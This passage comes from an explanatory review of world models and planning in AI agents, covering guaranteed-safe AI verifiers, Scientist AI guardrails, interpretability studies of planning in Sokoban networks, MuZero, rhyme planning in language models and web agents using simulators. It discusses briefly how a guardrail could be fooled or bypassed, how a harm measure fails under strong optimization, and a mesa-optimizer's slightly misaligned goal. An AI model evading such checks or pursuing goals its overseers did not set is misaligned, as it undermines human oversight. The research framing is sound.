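- A world model describes mathematically how the agent's outputs affect the world and how uncertain those effects are.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the agent meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

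The agent itself can be opaque. At the hospital, a language model could write the stock orders, and the verifier would release an order only if it could show that the chance of running out of insulin was below, say, one in 10,000. The verifier would then do part of the pharmacist's job. If the hospital trusted the verifier enough to stop requiring a signature, the agent could act without a person's approval, but the verifier would still check each order.

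The strength of the guarantee depends on each component, including the world model and the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, which means having no model, to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. A black-box simulator learned from data is at level 1, and causal models that experts have fully audited are at level 3. They rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10, which requires a proof short enough for people to read. Ordinary testing is near the bottom of the verifier scale, and strong guarantees start at level 8.

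The main objection is that a proof about a model holds in reality only as far as the model is true. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose the verifier proves that an agent will meet its specification for n steps, and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The agent will then meet the specification in reality with a probability of at least

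(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000 steps. To guarantee 99% over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about 0.00001, and engineers would need good evidence that it was that low.

Shorter periods help, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an agent for only a limited time, after which it goes into a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Engineers can also monitor whether the model's predictions come true and switch to a backup controller if they don't. A self-driving car, for instance, needs a backup that can bring it safely to a stop, because switching off its controller at speed would be dangerous.

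A critic might say that the world is too complex for any model to support such proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, which makes the guarantee weaker but keeps it honest. It doesn't have to predict people exactly, either. If the wards might use anything from 10 to 60 vials a day, the verifier can check the order against every amount in that range.
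- An AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The third reply is the most convincing. The second reply shows that an accurate model could exist, but it doesn't show that people could read it or audit it fully, as level 3 requires.

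The specification raises Byrnes's problem again. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a measure of harm that works in normal situations can fail once a strong planner optimizes against it. They require a specification that the agent can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. They also recommend starting with narrow tasks, such as building a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

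### World models that a verifier can check during learning

Experts can't write a world model by hand for every setting. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes that agents learn a world model in a form that a verifier can analyse while they are still learning. The paper's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse.

The designers write the task, such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", in formal logic, and software converts it into a reward. Training and verification then use the same definition of success. Learning is intractable for some kinds of logic, so Delgrange recommends a more limited kind that agents can learn from efficiently.

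The verifier then checks each change to the robot's policy. One method, safe policy improvement, keeps every world model that is consistent with the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it is provably an improvement under all of them. The robot also estimates how reliable its model is in each part of the warehouse. If the robot has trained mostly in the main corridor, its model may predict that a rarely used shortcut is safe because the robot has never seen a forklift there. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified.

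If something blocks the corridor, a language model writes a short program that describes the new situation. The verifier checks the program for errors, and the language model revises it until the robot can plan with it.

This is a research agenda, and Delgrange does not report a test of the whole system. The language model may write inconsistent programs, verification may be too slow to repeat after every revision, and errors in the specification may grow. But one part has advanced since SafeDreamer. Deep SPI, which Delgrange, Raphaël Avalos and Willem Röpke published in 2026, extends the theory of safe policy improvement to deep reinforcement learning. SafeDreamer kept measured safety violations low but did not guarantee safe policy improvement. Delgrange notes that Deep SPI does not yet provide a practical algorithm that uses the world model to choose actions.

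### Scientist AI: a predictor without a goal

Bengio's Scientist AI, which he and several colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps the predictor and removes the objective. The system generates theories that could explain its data and estimates how probable each one is. To answer a question, it averages over the theories:

P(answer | question, data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

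It can then act as a guardrail for another AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate exceeds a limit. Suppose the stockroom agent proposes changing its insulin supplier. One theory, with a probability of 90%, gives a 1% chance of a serious shortage, and a second, with a probability of 10%, gives a 40% chance. The overall risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4.9%. If the limit is 2%, the guardrail blocks the change, although a system that relied only on the more likely theory would have allowed it.

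The calculation is usually too large to do exactly. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a neural network can approximate it and should get closer to the correct probabilities as the network grows and trains for longer. We can't infer from this how far off any particular network is. The theories also have to include one that is close to the truth, and somebody still has to define harm.

A system without an objective has no reason to resist being switched off, because no outcome is better for it than any other. But a simple loop can turn it into an agent. A program lists the possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve some goal, carries out the most likely one and repeats. This is decision-time planning, with Scientist AI as the world model and the programmer's goal as the objective.

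Bengio does not deny this, and in the longer term he wants to build agents in much the same way. The program would query the predictor for the probability that an action achieves the goal while remaining safe. Because the same predictor would choose the actions and check them, Bengio expects that the agent would not learn to fool its guardrail, as a separately trained agent might. But the predictor's mistakes would affect both the choice and the check. If it underestimated an action's danger, it could recommend the action and then approve it. Wang and colleagues point out that an evaluation is worth less when the evaluator is not independent of the system it evaluates.

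The design also does not stop other people from omitting the safety condition. A company could keep the predictor on its own servers and refuse requests that leave the condition out, but anyone with a copy of the predictor could write the planning loop without it.

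## Experiments in games: does looking ahead make the difference?

The four views differ on how much looking ahead changes an agent. Games are a good place to test this, because researchers can remove the planner or the world model, keep the rest of the agent and compare the scores. Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and makes the level unsolvable. Sokoban is therefore a small test of LeCun's argument that agents should foresee mistakes they can't undo.

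### An agent with a built-in imagination

Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the DeepMind agent whose "imagination" attracted press coverage that year. They tested it on Sokoban levels with four boxes. A program generated a new level for each game, so the agent couldn't memorize solutions. To choose a move, the agent goes through four steps:

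1. A learned world model takes the current picture of the board and a possible move, and predicts the next picture and the reward.
2. The agent produces one rollout for each possible move. The rollout starts with that move, and a small policy picks the moves after it. This policy learns to imitate the whole agent, so the rollouts resemble what the agent would really do.
3. A network called the rollout encoder reads each rollout backward, from the last imagined step to the first, and condenses it into a set of numbers.
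4. A final network combines these summaries with the output of an ordinary model-free network, which sees only the real board, and chooses the move.

This agent learns through trial and error how to interpret its rollouts, instead of scoring them by a fixed rule as a conventional planner does. It can learn to ignore the parts that tend to be wrong.

With rollouts of five steps, the imagination-augmented agent solved 85% of levels. A standard model-free agent solved less than 60% after a billion steps of training, and one with slightly more parameters than the imagination-augmented agent solved 70%. The advantage was also large on levels with more boxes than in training. With seven boxes, the imagination-augmented agent solved 53% of levels and the standard agent solved 23%.

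Weber and colleagues tested whether this improvement came from the predictions or only from the extra networks. They replaced the world model with a "copy model" that always returned the current picture of the board, and kept the design, the number of trainable parameters and the amount of computation the same. The agent did far worse, so it needed the predictions.

The rollouts were short compared with the roughly 50 steps the best agents took to finish a level. Five steps are enough to show that a box is about to get stuck against a wall. Rollouts of 15 steps raised the score to above 90%, but they made the agent much slower, and each further increase in length generally helped less. So most of the benefit came from looking about five steps ahead, a tenth of the number needed to finish a level. The agent's objective still covered the whole level, because training rewarded it for finishing.

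Weber and colleagues also gave the agent a much worse world model, whose rollouts omitted or duplicated objects. The agent did about as well as before, scoring slightly higher, probably by chance. They then replaced the rollout encoder with the conventional method of adding up predicted rewards. With the accurate model, this version did no better than the standard model-free agent, and with the flawed one its score collapsed. The agent therefore benefited from the predictions only when it also learned how far to trust them.

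The imagination-augmented agent also needed fewer simulated steps. It solved 87% of levels with about 1,400 steps per level, while a conventional tree search with a nearly perfect world model needed about 25,000 to solve as many. The tree search solved 95% when it could use 100,000.

### A network without a world model does better

These results make a good case for building a world model into an agent, but two years later a DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers weakened it considerably. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), which has no world model or planner and learns by ordinary trial and error. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, for a total of nine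 rounds of computation.

| System | Built-in world model? | Levels solved after 20 million steps | Levels solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | No | 80% | 99% |
| Large image-recognition network (ResNet) | No | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | No | 25% | 92% |
| Imagination-augmented agent, 15-step rollouts | Yes | 21% | 84% |

The 84% comes from a rerun of the 2017 design, which originally scored about 90% with rollouts of this length. Guez and colleagues note in a footnote that the training differed in two ways. The rerun trained the agent on a fixed set of levels and tested it on a separate set, instead of continually giving it new levels. It also trained the world model alongside the agent, instead of beforehand on recorded games. The paper's appendix gives the rerun's test score as 88% instead of 84%. None of this changes the ranking much, because even 90%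 is well below DRC's 99%.

The plain convolutional network solved 92%, while the standard agent of 2017, a smaller network of the same general type with three convolutional layers instead of nine, solved less than 60%. Guez and colleagues also used a different training algorithm, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to size. But the imagination-augmented agent's lead in 2017 was probably due in part to a weak baseline.

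DRC also behaved in ways that people usually associate with planning. Its score fell by 3.5 percentage points on levels with seven boxes, compared with 34 for the 2017 imagination-augmented agent. When Guez and colleagues made it stand still for a few steps at the start of harder levels, it solved about 5% more of them. An agent that simply reacted to the board would gain nothing from waiting, because the board doesn't change.

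Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in less than 48 minutes of computing, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% but took 10 hours.

Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, under which an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from little data and benefit from extra time to think. DRC meets that definition, but a large collection of good learned rules of thumb could produce the same behaviour if some of them happened to work better after a pause. To settle this, researchers had to examine what the network computes.

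### Finding the plan inside the network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues did this with a DRC agent they had trained. They required evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them, and looked for it in three stages.

They first used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square of the board, one probe predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that were given only the board, so the network had already computed much of this information. Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a map of routes connecting boxes to targets.

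The network builds this map by extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, working on several routes at once. In some levels it first draws an obvious route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one when the obvious route turns out to be blocked. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the map predicted its later actions more and more accurately.

A probe can read information that a network never uses, so in the last stage Bush and colleagues changed the map to see whether the agent's behaviour changed too. They made levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then altered the network's internal numbers to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and to point the agent, or a box, toward the long route. As a control, they changed the numbers by the same amount in random directions. The table gives the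 share of attempts in which the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe's direction | Agent's route: random direction | Box's route: probe's direction | Box's route: random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changing the plan therefore changed what the agent did, usually over a whole level. The agent also began to form plans at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra thinking time, which suggests that the extra time helps by improving the plans.

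The levels in this test were handmade and fairly simple. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) ran a similar test on hard levels. Its probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49% of the time, or 82% if success in any one of the three alternative directions was enough. The agent tended not to follow changes that would have got a box stuck. Changes to the agent's own planned route worked much less often on these levels, at 7% and 21% by the same two measures.

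They also found that the agent often walks in circles at the start of a level, though nobody taught it to. During these loops its plan changes 60% faster than at other times. The agent receives a small penalty for each step, but the loops give it more rounds of computation before it makes a move it can't take back.

### Does the network compare plans?

Planning involves comparing possible courses of action as well as having a plan, and the evidence that the network makes such comparisons was mixed. Bush and colleagues took the revised routes as a sign that the network evaluates its plans. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it holds several complete plans at once and picks the one with the highest value, though they had low confidence in this negative result.

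A later study by the same laboratory, FAR.AI, explains how the network can choose between routes without such a list. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to particular parts of the network's memory. One part, for example, has a high value on each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. The network's weights then do three things with these values:

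- They extend a route one square at a time in the direction of travel, so they encode where a push will move a box.
- They give negative values to walls and other obstacles. A negative value spreads back along the route that led to the obstacle and erases its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative.
- They make competing directions on the same square suppress each other until only the strongest remains.

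In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, and within two moves one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. Erasing the memory in the 59 parts that hold the plan lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 points for the other 37 parts.

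The network therefore predicts where moves lead and compares routes. This counts as implicit planning, although the network compares fragments of routes instead of scoring complete futures. The theorem by Richens and colleagues leaves open whether an agent uses the world model it contains, but there is direct evidence that this network does. The network is small, with about 1.3 million parameters, and everything that matters in the game is visible on a grid. Bush and colleagues found similar signs in a simplified Pac-Man and in another type of network, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

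This result complicates both safety views. A developer who leaves out the planner to avoid long-term planning may get one anyway. That planner won't have the readable parts that make an explicit one attractive to LeCun and Bengio. Researchers needed several studies to work out how even this small one operates.

### How MuZero searches

Sokoban shows that an agent can do without a built-in planner. It doesn't show what a built-in planner contributes when an agent has one. The most thorough test of that question uses DeepMind's MuZero, which chooses a move with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

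1. A network turns the agent's recent observations into a hidden state, which becomes the root of a tree of possible futures.
2. The search moves down the tree. At each branch it favours actions that have led to high scores so far, that the policy recommends or that it has seldom tried.
3. When it reaches an untried action, the world model predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A value function estimates how much reward would follow after that, and the policy suggests what to try next.
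4. The search uses these estimates to update the score of every action on the path it took.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then picks a move, with a preference for the moves it tried most often.

Suppose the policy gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The search runs 50 times and tries the moves 10, 35 and 5 times, because the second move keeps leading to better results. The agent will then probably play the second move. Training also adjusts the policy toward the search's proportions of 20%, 70% and 10%. In the next similar position, the policy favors the second move from the start, and the search can use its time to look for an even better one.

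The same search therefore has three uses. During training, it provides the targets the policy learns from, and it picks the moves, which determines what experience the agent collects. After training, it still picks the moves, and this is the only use that helps the agent once it is deployed.

### What the search contributes

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated these uses by switching them on and off. They ran MuZero on eight tasks: Sokoban, Go on a 9-by-9 board, three arcade games, including Pac-Man, and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. A score of 0% means the agent does no better than an untrained one, and 100% means it does as well as the full system.

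| Search supplies learning targets | Search picks moves in training | Search picks moves after training | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (looks one step ahead) | No | No | 46.7% |
| Yes | No | No | 68.5% |
| No (looks one step ahead) | Yes | No | 66.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 90.3% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Using search in training, in both roles, raised the median score by about 44 percentage points. Also using it after training added about 10 more. So roughly four-fifths of the benefit came from what the agent learned with search, and the agent kept most of that benefit when it acted from its policy alone. Even the version in the first row uses the world model to look one step ahead, so the comparison understates the model's total contribution.

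Individual tasks varied widely around the medians. Search after training was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed pendulum upright, but it made little difference in most other tasks. Better learning targets helped more in Sokoban and Go, while better moves during training helped more in most of the arcade games. Those moves presumably took the agent to parts of the game it would otherwise rarely have seen.

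Hamrick and colleagues also found that an agent that looked only two steps ahead during training still learned reasonably strong policies, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search improved results in those two games but made the agent worse at the simplified Pac-Man.

Looking two steps ahead is nearly enough in Go, even though a move can matter 50 moves later, because the value function estimates how the game will go after the second step. This matters for proposals to make agents safer by shortening their horizon, since limiting how deep an agent searches doesn't limit how far into the future its objective reaches.

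### Does planning help in new situations?

Hamrick and colleagues tested a common argument for world models, that an agent can use them to handle situations it has never met. They changed what MuZero faced after training, and the results were mostly disappointing.

They first allowed much more search per move. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than with the usual number, possibly because small errors in the world model build up over longer rollouts. Then they replaced the learned world model with the game's own simulator, which makes no errors, and the median gain was only about 2 points. A better model helped little because the search also depends on the policy and the value function, which had not changed.

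Replacing the tree search with one that tries every action in turn and ignores the policy made this dependence obvious. Scores fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. The value function had been trained mostly on situations the policy leads to, and its estimates were poor elsewhere. In Sokoban, an agent that tried each move once and took the one with the highest estimated value did much worse than one that followed its policy without searching.

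In another experiment, agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in the simplified Pac-Man and were then tested on new ones. Search with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to about 125 simulations, but lowered them beyond that. Search with the perfect simulator helped more, especially for the agents that had trained on few mazes, but their scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new mazes.

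Hamrick and colleagues conclude that an agent may not need a world model in a new situation if its policy and value function work there, and that the model can't make up for them if they don't. This is a problem for advocates of planning, but the tests changed the maze and kept the objective the same. LeCun's argument is mainly about new objectives. V-JEPA 2 is better evidence on that point because it could take a picture of the desired result as its goal. The MuZero evidence is also limited because the agent learned one task at a time, mostly in games with little hidden information or randomness.

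### Planning a rhyme

If a Sokoban network can learn to plan without a planner, a language model might too. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most tests of this use rhyming couplets, because ending the second line well requires preparing for its last word.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, completes a couplet. In the main example, as described by Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) in *What's the plan?*, the first line was about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model compared his hunger to "a starving rabbit". The Anthropic researchers found that the model represented "rabbit" internally at the end of the first line, before writing any of the second. When they suppressed this representation, the model ended the line with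 "habit" much more often. It also changed the words before it, so that the hunger became "a powerful habit". They could also insert the word "green", which doesn't rhyme, and get a line that ended in "green".

This is the same kind of evidence as in Sokoban, since changing the internal plan changes the behaviour. But Maar and colleagues point out that it consists of a few examples from one model, and that outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't release the model. They instead tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they calculated how its internal numbers differ between lines that end in, say, "-ing" and lines that end in "-ight". Adding this difference at a single point near the end of the first line made most models rhyme with the new sound about as often as they normally rhyme with the original one. It often changed the middle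 of the second line as well. They conclude that implicit planning is universal in language models of this size.

Two other studies suggest that this conclusion is too strong. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined the line break, the last point before the model starts the second line. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme there. But when Ma and Rui replaced the numbers at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme, only one model, Gemma-3-27B, switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of attempts. The others hardly reacted and kept relying on the last word of the first line, so they may work out the rhyme from that word only when they need it. As in Sokoban, a successful probe did not show that the network uses what the probe finds.

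Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard for planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. A planned word must cause the model both to write that word later and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. They found clear cases over very short distances. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an". When they suppressed the representation of "accountant" in the largest model they examined in detail, which has 14 billion parameters, the model became less likely to write "an". Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters always wrote "a".

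In couplets, however, Hanna and Ameisen could change the final rhyme, but the new rhyme fitted the altered line no better than the original one. The models had selected a rhyme sound in advance without building the line toward it. Maar and colleagues got a more positive result, partly because they asked the easier question of whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance.

The ability grew with size in the models that Hanna and Ameisen tested, which are small by current standards. They suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own words, may create more pressure to plan. When a model learns to predict existing text, it always continues from the correct earlier words, so it never has to deal with the results of its own bad preparation. The leading language-model agents have had a lot of reinforcement learning. So far, though, the rhyme experiments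 show models preparing for one later word, which is much less than comparing the results of several courses of action.

### Who set the goals

People wrote the reward for every game in these experiments. Weber and colleagues showed how much the reward affects the best strategy, using a simplified Pac-Man. They defined five tasks by changing five numbers: the rewards for moving, eating food, eating a power pill, eating a ghost and being caught by one. In one task the best strategy was to hunt ghosts, and in another it was to clear a small area and keep running away. The imagination-augmented agent used the same world model for all five tasks and beat the standard agent at each. But it had to train separately for each task, and it didn't choose which tasks it was given.

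The Sokoban network comes closest to an exception. Its reward falls by 0.1 for every step, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its internal values for routes ignore length. It usually takes the shorter route only because that route is the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers could use this quirk to make it take the longer one. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, and note that this goal differs slightly from the one in the reward. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, and the network chose neither the reward nor its own goal, which is a by-product of training.

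In these games, planning made agents better at finishing a task unaided, though none of them chose its own goal. Planning helped mostly by improving what the agents learned in training. One network learned to plan even though it had no built-in planner.

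## Experiments with language-model agents: what does a simulator add?

A board game has few legal moves and fixed rules, so a world model of it can be nearly perfect. A language-model agent deals with websites, mail servers and suppliers, which are much harder to predict. Researchers have tried three ways of helping such an agent look ahead. Suppose the hospital's stockroom agent is deciding whether to cancel an order.

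- **A simulator it may call.** The agent can ask a simulator what cancelling would lead to before it decides. It also decides whether to ask at all.
- **A search over imagined steps.** Software around the language model lists several possible actions, has a world model predict the result of each, scores the results and carries out the best action.
- **Training on results.** Developers train the language model itself to predict what follows from an action, so it can work out the effect of cancelling in its own reasoning.

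An agent that calls a simulator or searches over imagined steps uses an explicit world model to plan at decision time. Training instead teaches the language model to make the predictions itself.

### What language models can plan unaided

A simulator adds less to a model that already plans well, and until recently language models planned badly. The usual test is Blocksworld, in which the planner must rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern. *PlanBench* (2022), a test suite from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, found language models "pretty ineffective in reasoning about actions and change", and a later update found the same of GPT-4. In 2024 Kambhampati and colleagues argued that such models could support planning but could not produce correct plans alone, because they had no internal world model.

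That year OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1. Kambhampati's group first tested it in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) and tested it more fully in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). The model solved 97.8% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. It solved 52.8% when the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, and 37.3% when they used random names. Earlier models had solved at most a few percent of the disguised problems.

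In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models without tools against the best conventional planning programs on much harder problems. They wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks, and repeated every task with random strings in place of the names.

| System | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
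|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognized four of the eight domains despite the random names. In the other four it still solved 134 tasks, compared with 141 under the ordinary names. The conventional planner Scorpion Maidu did better on Sokoban, solving 22 of the 45 tasks while Gemini solved 15. Conventional planners also typically need only seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large clusters of graphics chips.

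Kambhampati's 2024 conclusion therefore no longer holds for these tests. But the tests are weak evidence of whether a language model knows how the world works, because the prompt supplies the world model by stating all the rules, and the language model only has to plan with it.

Some of the plans also follow a fixed procedure that requires no comparison of alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini solve Blocksworld tasks by putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro could solve problems with over 100 goal blocks, while conventional planners reached their limit at about 25. When the researchers put two goal blocks in each tower, so that the simplest procedure was no longer the best one, Gemini still solved about 58% of problems,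 but its plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

Planning pipelines mainly help models that do poorly without them. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested a pipeline built around PDDL, the standard formal language for describing planning problems. GPT-5.4 did far better on PlanBench with the pipeline than without it, while Gemini-3-flash solved about 97% either way.

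### An exact simulator that most models used badly

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a simulator as a tool. It tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 that can process both images and text. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole, find their way around a home, move objects with a robot arm and play Sokoban. Before any move, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment, see the result and then decide what to do in the original. The prompt explained this option and gave examples.

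| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it called the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 66% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | almost 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 53% |
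| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 7% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average when they had the simulator. Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every task, and its average fell the most. GPT-5's average hardly changed, but its success rate in the frozen lake game rose from 77% to 89%. The published usage rates imply that each model played 64 lake games, so GPT-5 won about eight more, and some of that gain may be chance. When Qian and colleagues forced the agents to simulate each action before taking it, average success fell on all four tasks, and it fell further than when simulation was optional.

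They also gave the models questions about images, with a video generator as the simulator. Accuracy barely changed, and GPT-5 never called the generator.

Since the copy of the environment made no errors, bad predictions can't explain the losses in the four agent tasks. Qian and colleagues attribute them to poor "foresight governance", meaning that the agents were bad at deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and acting on it. Some agents kept simulating and replanning without making progress. Others used the simulator only to confirm a guess. This explanation is less certain than the scores, because GPT-4o helped to label the reasons for each success and failure. Agents that called the simulator more often also failed more often, but that may be partly because hard tasks prompt more calls.

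The explanation fits the evidence from games. DeepMind's imagination-augmented agent benefited from its rollouts only because it had been trained to interpret them, whereas these nine models had only a prompt. Newer models may do better, since GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were the most recent of the nine and the only two to improve. Qian and colleagues did not test Claude or Gemini because of the cost.

### A search over imagined web pages

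An agent can't misjudge when to simulate if the software around it decides. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built such a system, WebDreamer, for agents that use websites. At each step it does the following:

1. GPT-4o looks at the page, proposes several actions, such as clicking "Electronics", and discards those that are clearly irrelevant.
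2. A language model acts as the world model and describes in a few sentences how the page would change after each remaining action.
3. GPT-4o scores each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the system averages several such scores.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

The table gives the percentage of web tasks completed in each of three sets. Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live use real websites, while VisualWebArena uses copies that researchers can reset.

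| Method | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No looking ahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as world model | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, small model trained on web pages | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| WebDreamer, same small model without that training | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Tree search with real clicks | 26.2 | – | – |

The two real-website sets had only about 100 tasks each, so the improvement on Mind2Web-Live amounts to five tasks. But WebDreamer improved results on all three sets. To check that the predictions mattered, Gu and colleagues removed the world model on shopping tasks and had GPT-4o score the proposed actions directly, which gave only a small part of the benefit. The quality of the predictions also mattered, since WebDreamer with the untrained small model did no better than the ordinary agent on two of the three sets.

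The tree search did slightly better than WebDreamer, but it explores by taking actions on the site itself and then undoing them. That is impossible on a live site, where an agent can't undo actions such as placing an order or deleting an account. The tree search was also slow, averaging 749 seconds on one group of tasks, compared with 184 for WebDreamer and 68 for the ordinary agent.

WebDreamer worked best when it simulated only one step ahead. With two or three steps it still beat the ordinary agent, but by less, because the language model began to simulate clicks on things that were not on the predicted page. After a few such steps, every option looked promising. The useful range was much longer in Sokoban, where five simulated steps gave most of the benefit.

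### How long a simulation stays accurate

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably a language model can simulate a whole task. They trained two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of recorded interactions with text environments. The environments included household chores, science experiments, a text adventure and WebShop, a mock shopping site. For the chores and experiments, the trained models predicted the next result word for word in over 98% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples but no training on the recordings, did so in 77% of cases for the chores and 73% for the experiments.

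To test longer sequences, Li and colleagues let an agent do an entire task inside the simulator, then replayed its actions in the original environment. The consistency ratio compares the two ways of working:

consistency = success of the replayed actions / success when the agent works in the original environment

In WebShop, for instance, GPT-5 completed 51% of tasks directly but only 31% by replaying actions that had worked in the simulator, a ratio of 0.61. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio for the 7-billion-parameter simulator was 0.91 to 0.96 in the three environments with fixed rules and 0.67 in WebShop. For the other simulator, it was 0.88 to 0.98 in the fixed-rule environments and 0.76 in WebShop.

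The shopping site is harder because the simulator has to invent search results. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The stockroom agent's simulator would therefore probably do much better if it started from the supplier's catalogue. Consistency was also lower for weak agents, because their odd choices led the simulator into situations that were rare in its training data. Training the simulator on records from several agents, instead of one strong one, helped.

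Li and colleagues then used the simulator to keep agents from making a mistake they can't undo. In WebShop, a task ends when the agent checks out, even if the wrong item is in the basket. The researchers had the agent simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. All seven agents improved. With up to four checks per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 61% to 65% and GPT-5 from 51% to 54%. More checks did not always help, as GPT-4-turbo rose from 18% to 33% with up to two checks but only to 26% with up to fifty.

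This supports LeCun's argument about irreversible actions, but the simulator had also learned to predict whether a purchase would count as a success, so some of the gain may come from its ability to judge the basket. Still, these agents benefited from an imperfect simulator when a fixed rule determined when to consult it and what to do with the answer, whereas Qian and colleagues' agents used a perfect simulator badly.

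### Training on predicting results

A record of an agent's work alternates between actions and results. Zhu points out that a language model trained on such records can learn a policy by predicting the next action and a world model by predicting the next result. Most agent training has focused on predicting actions.

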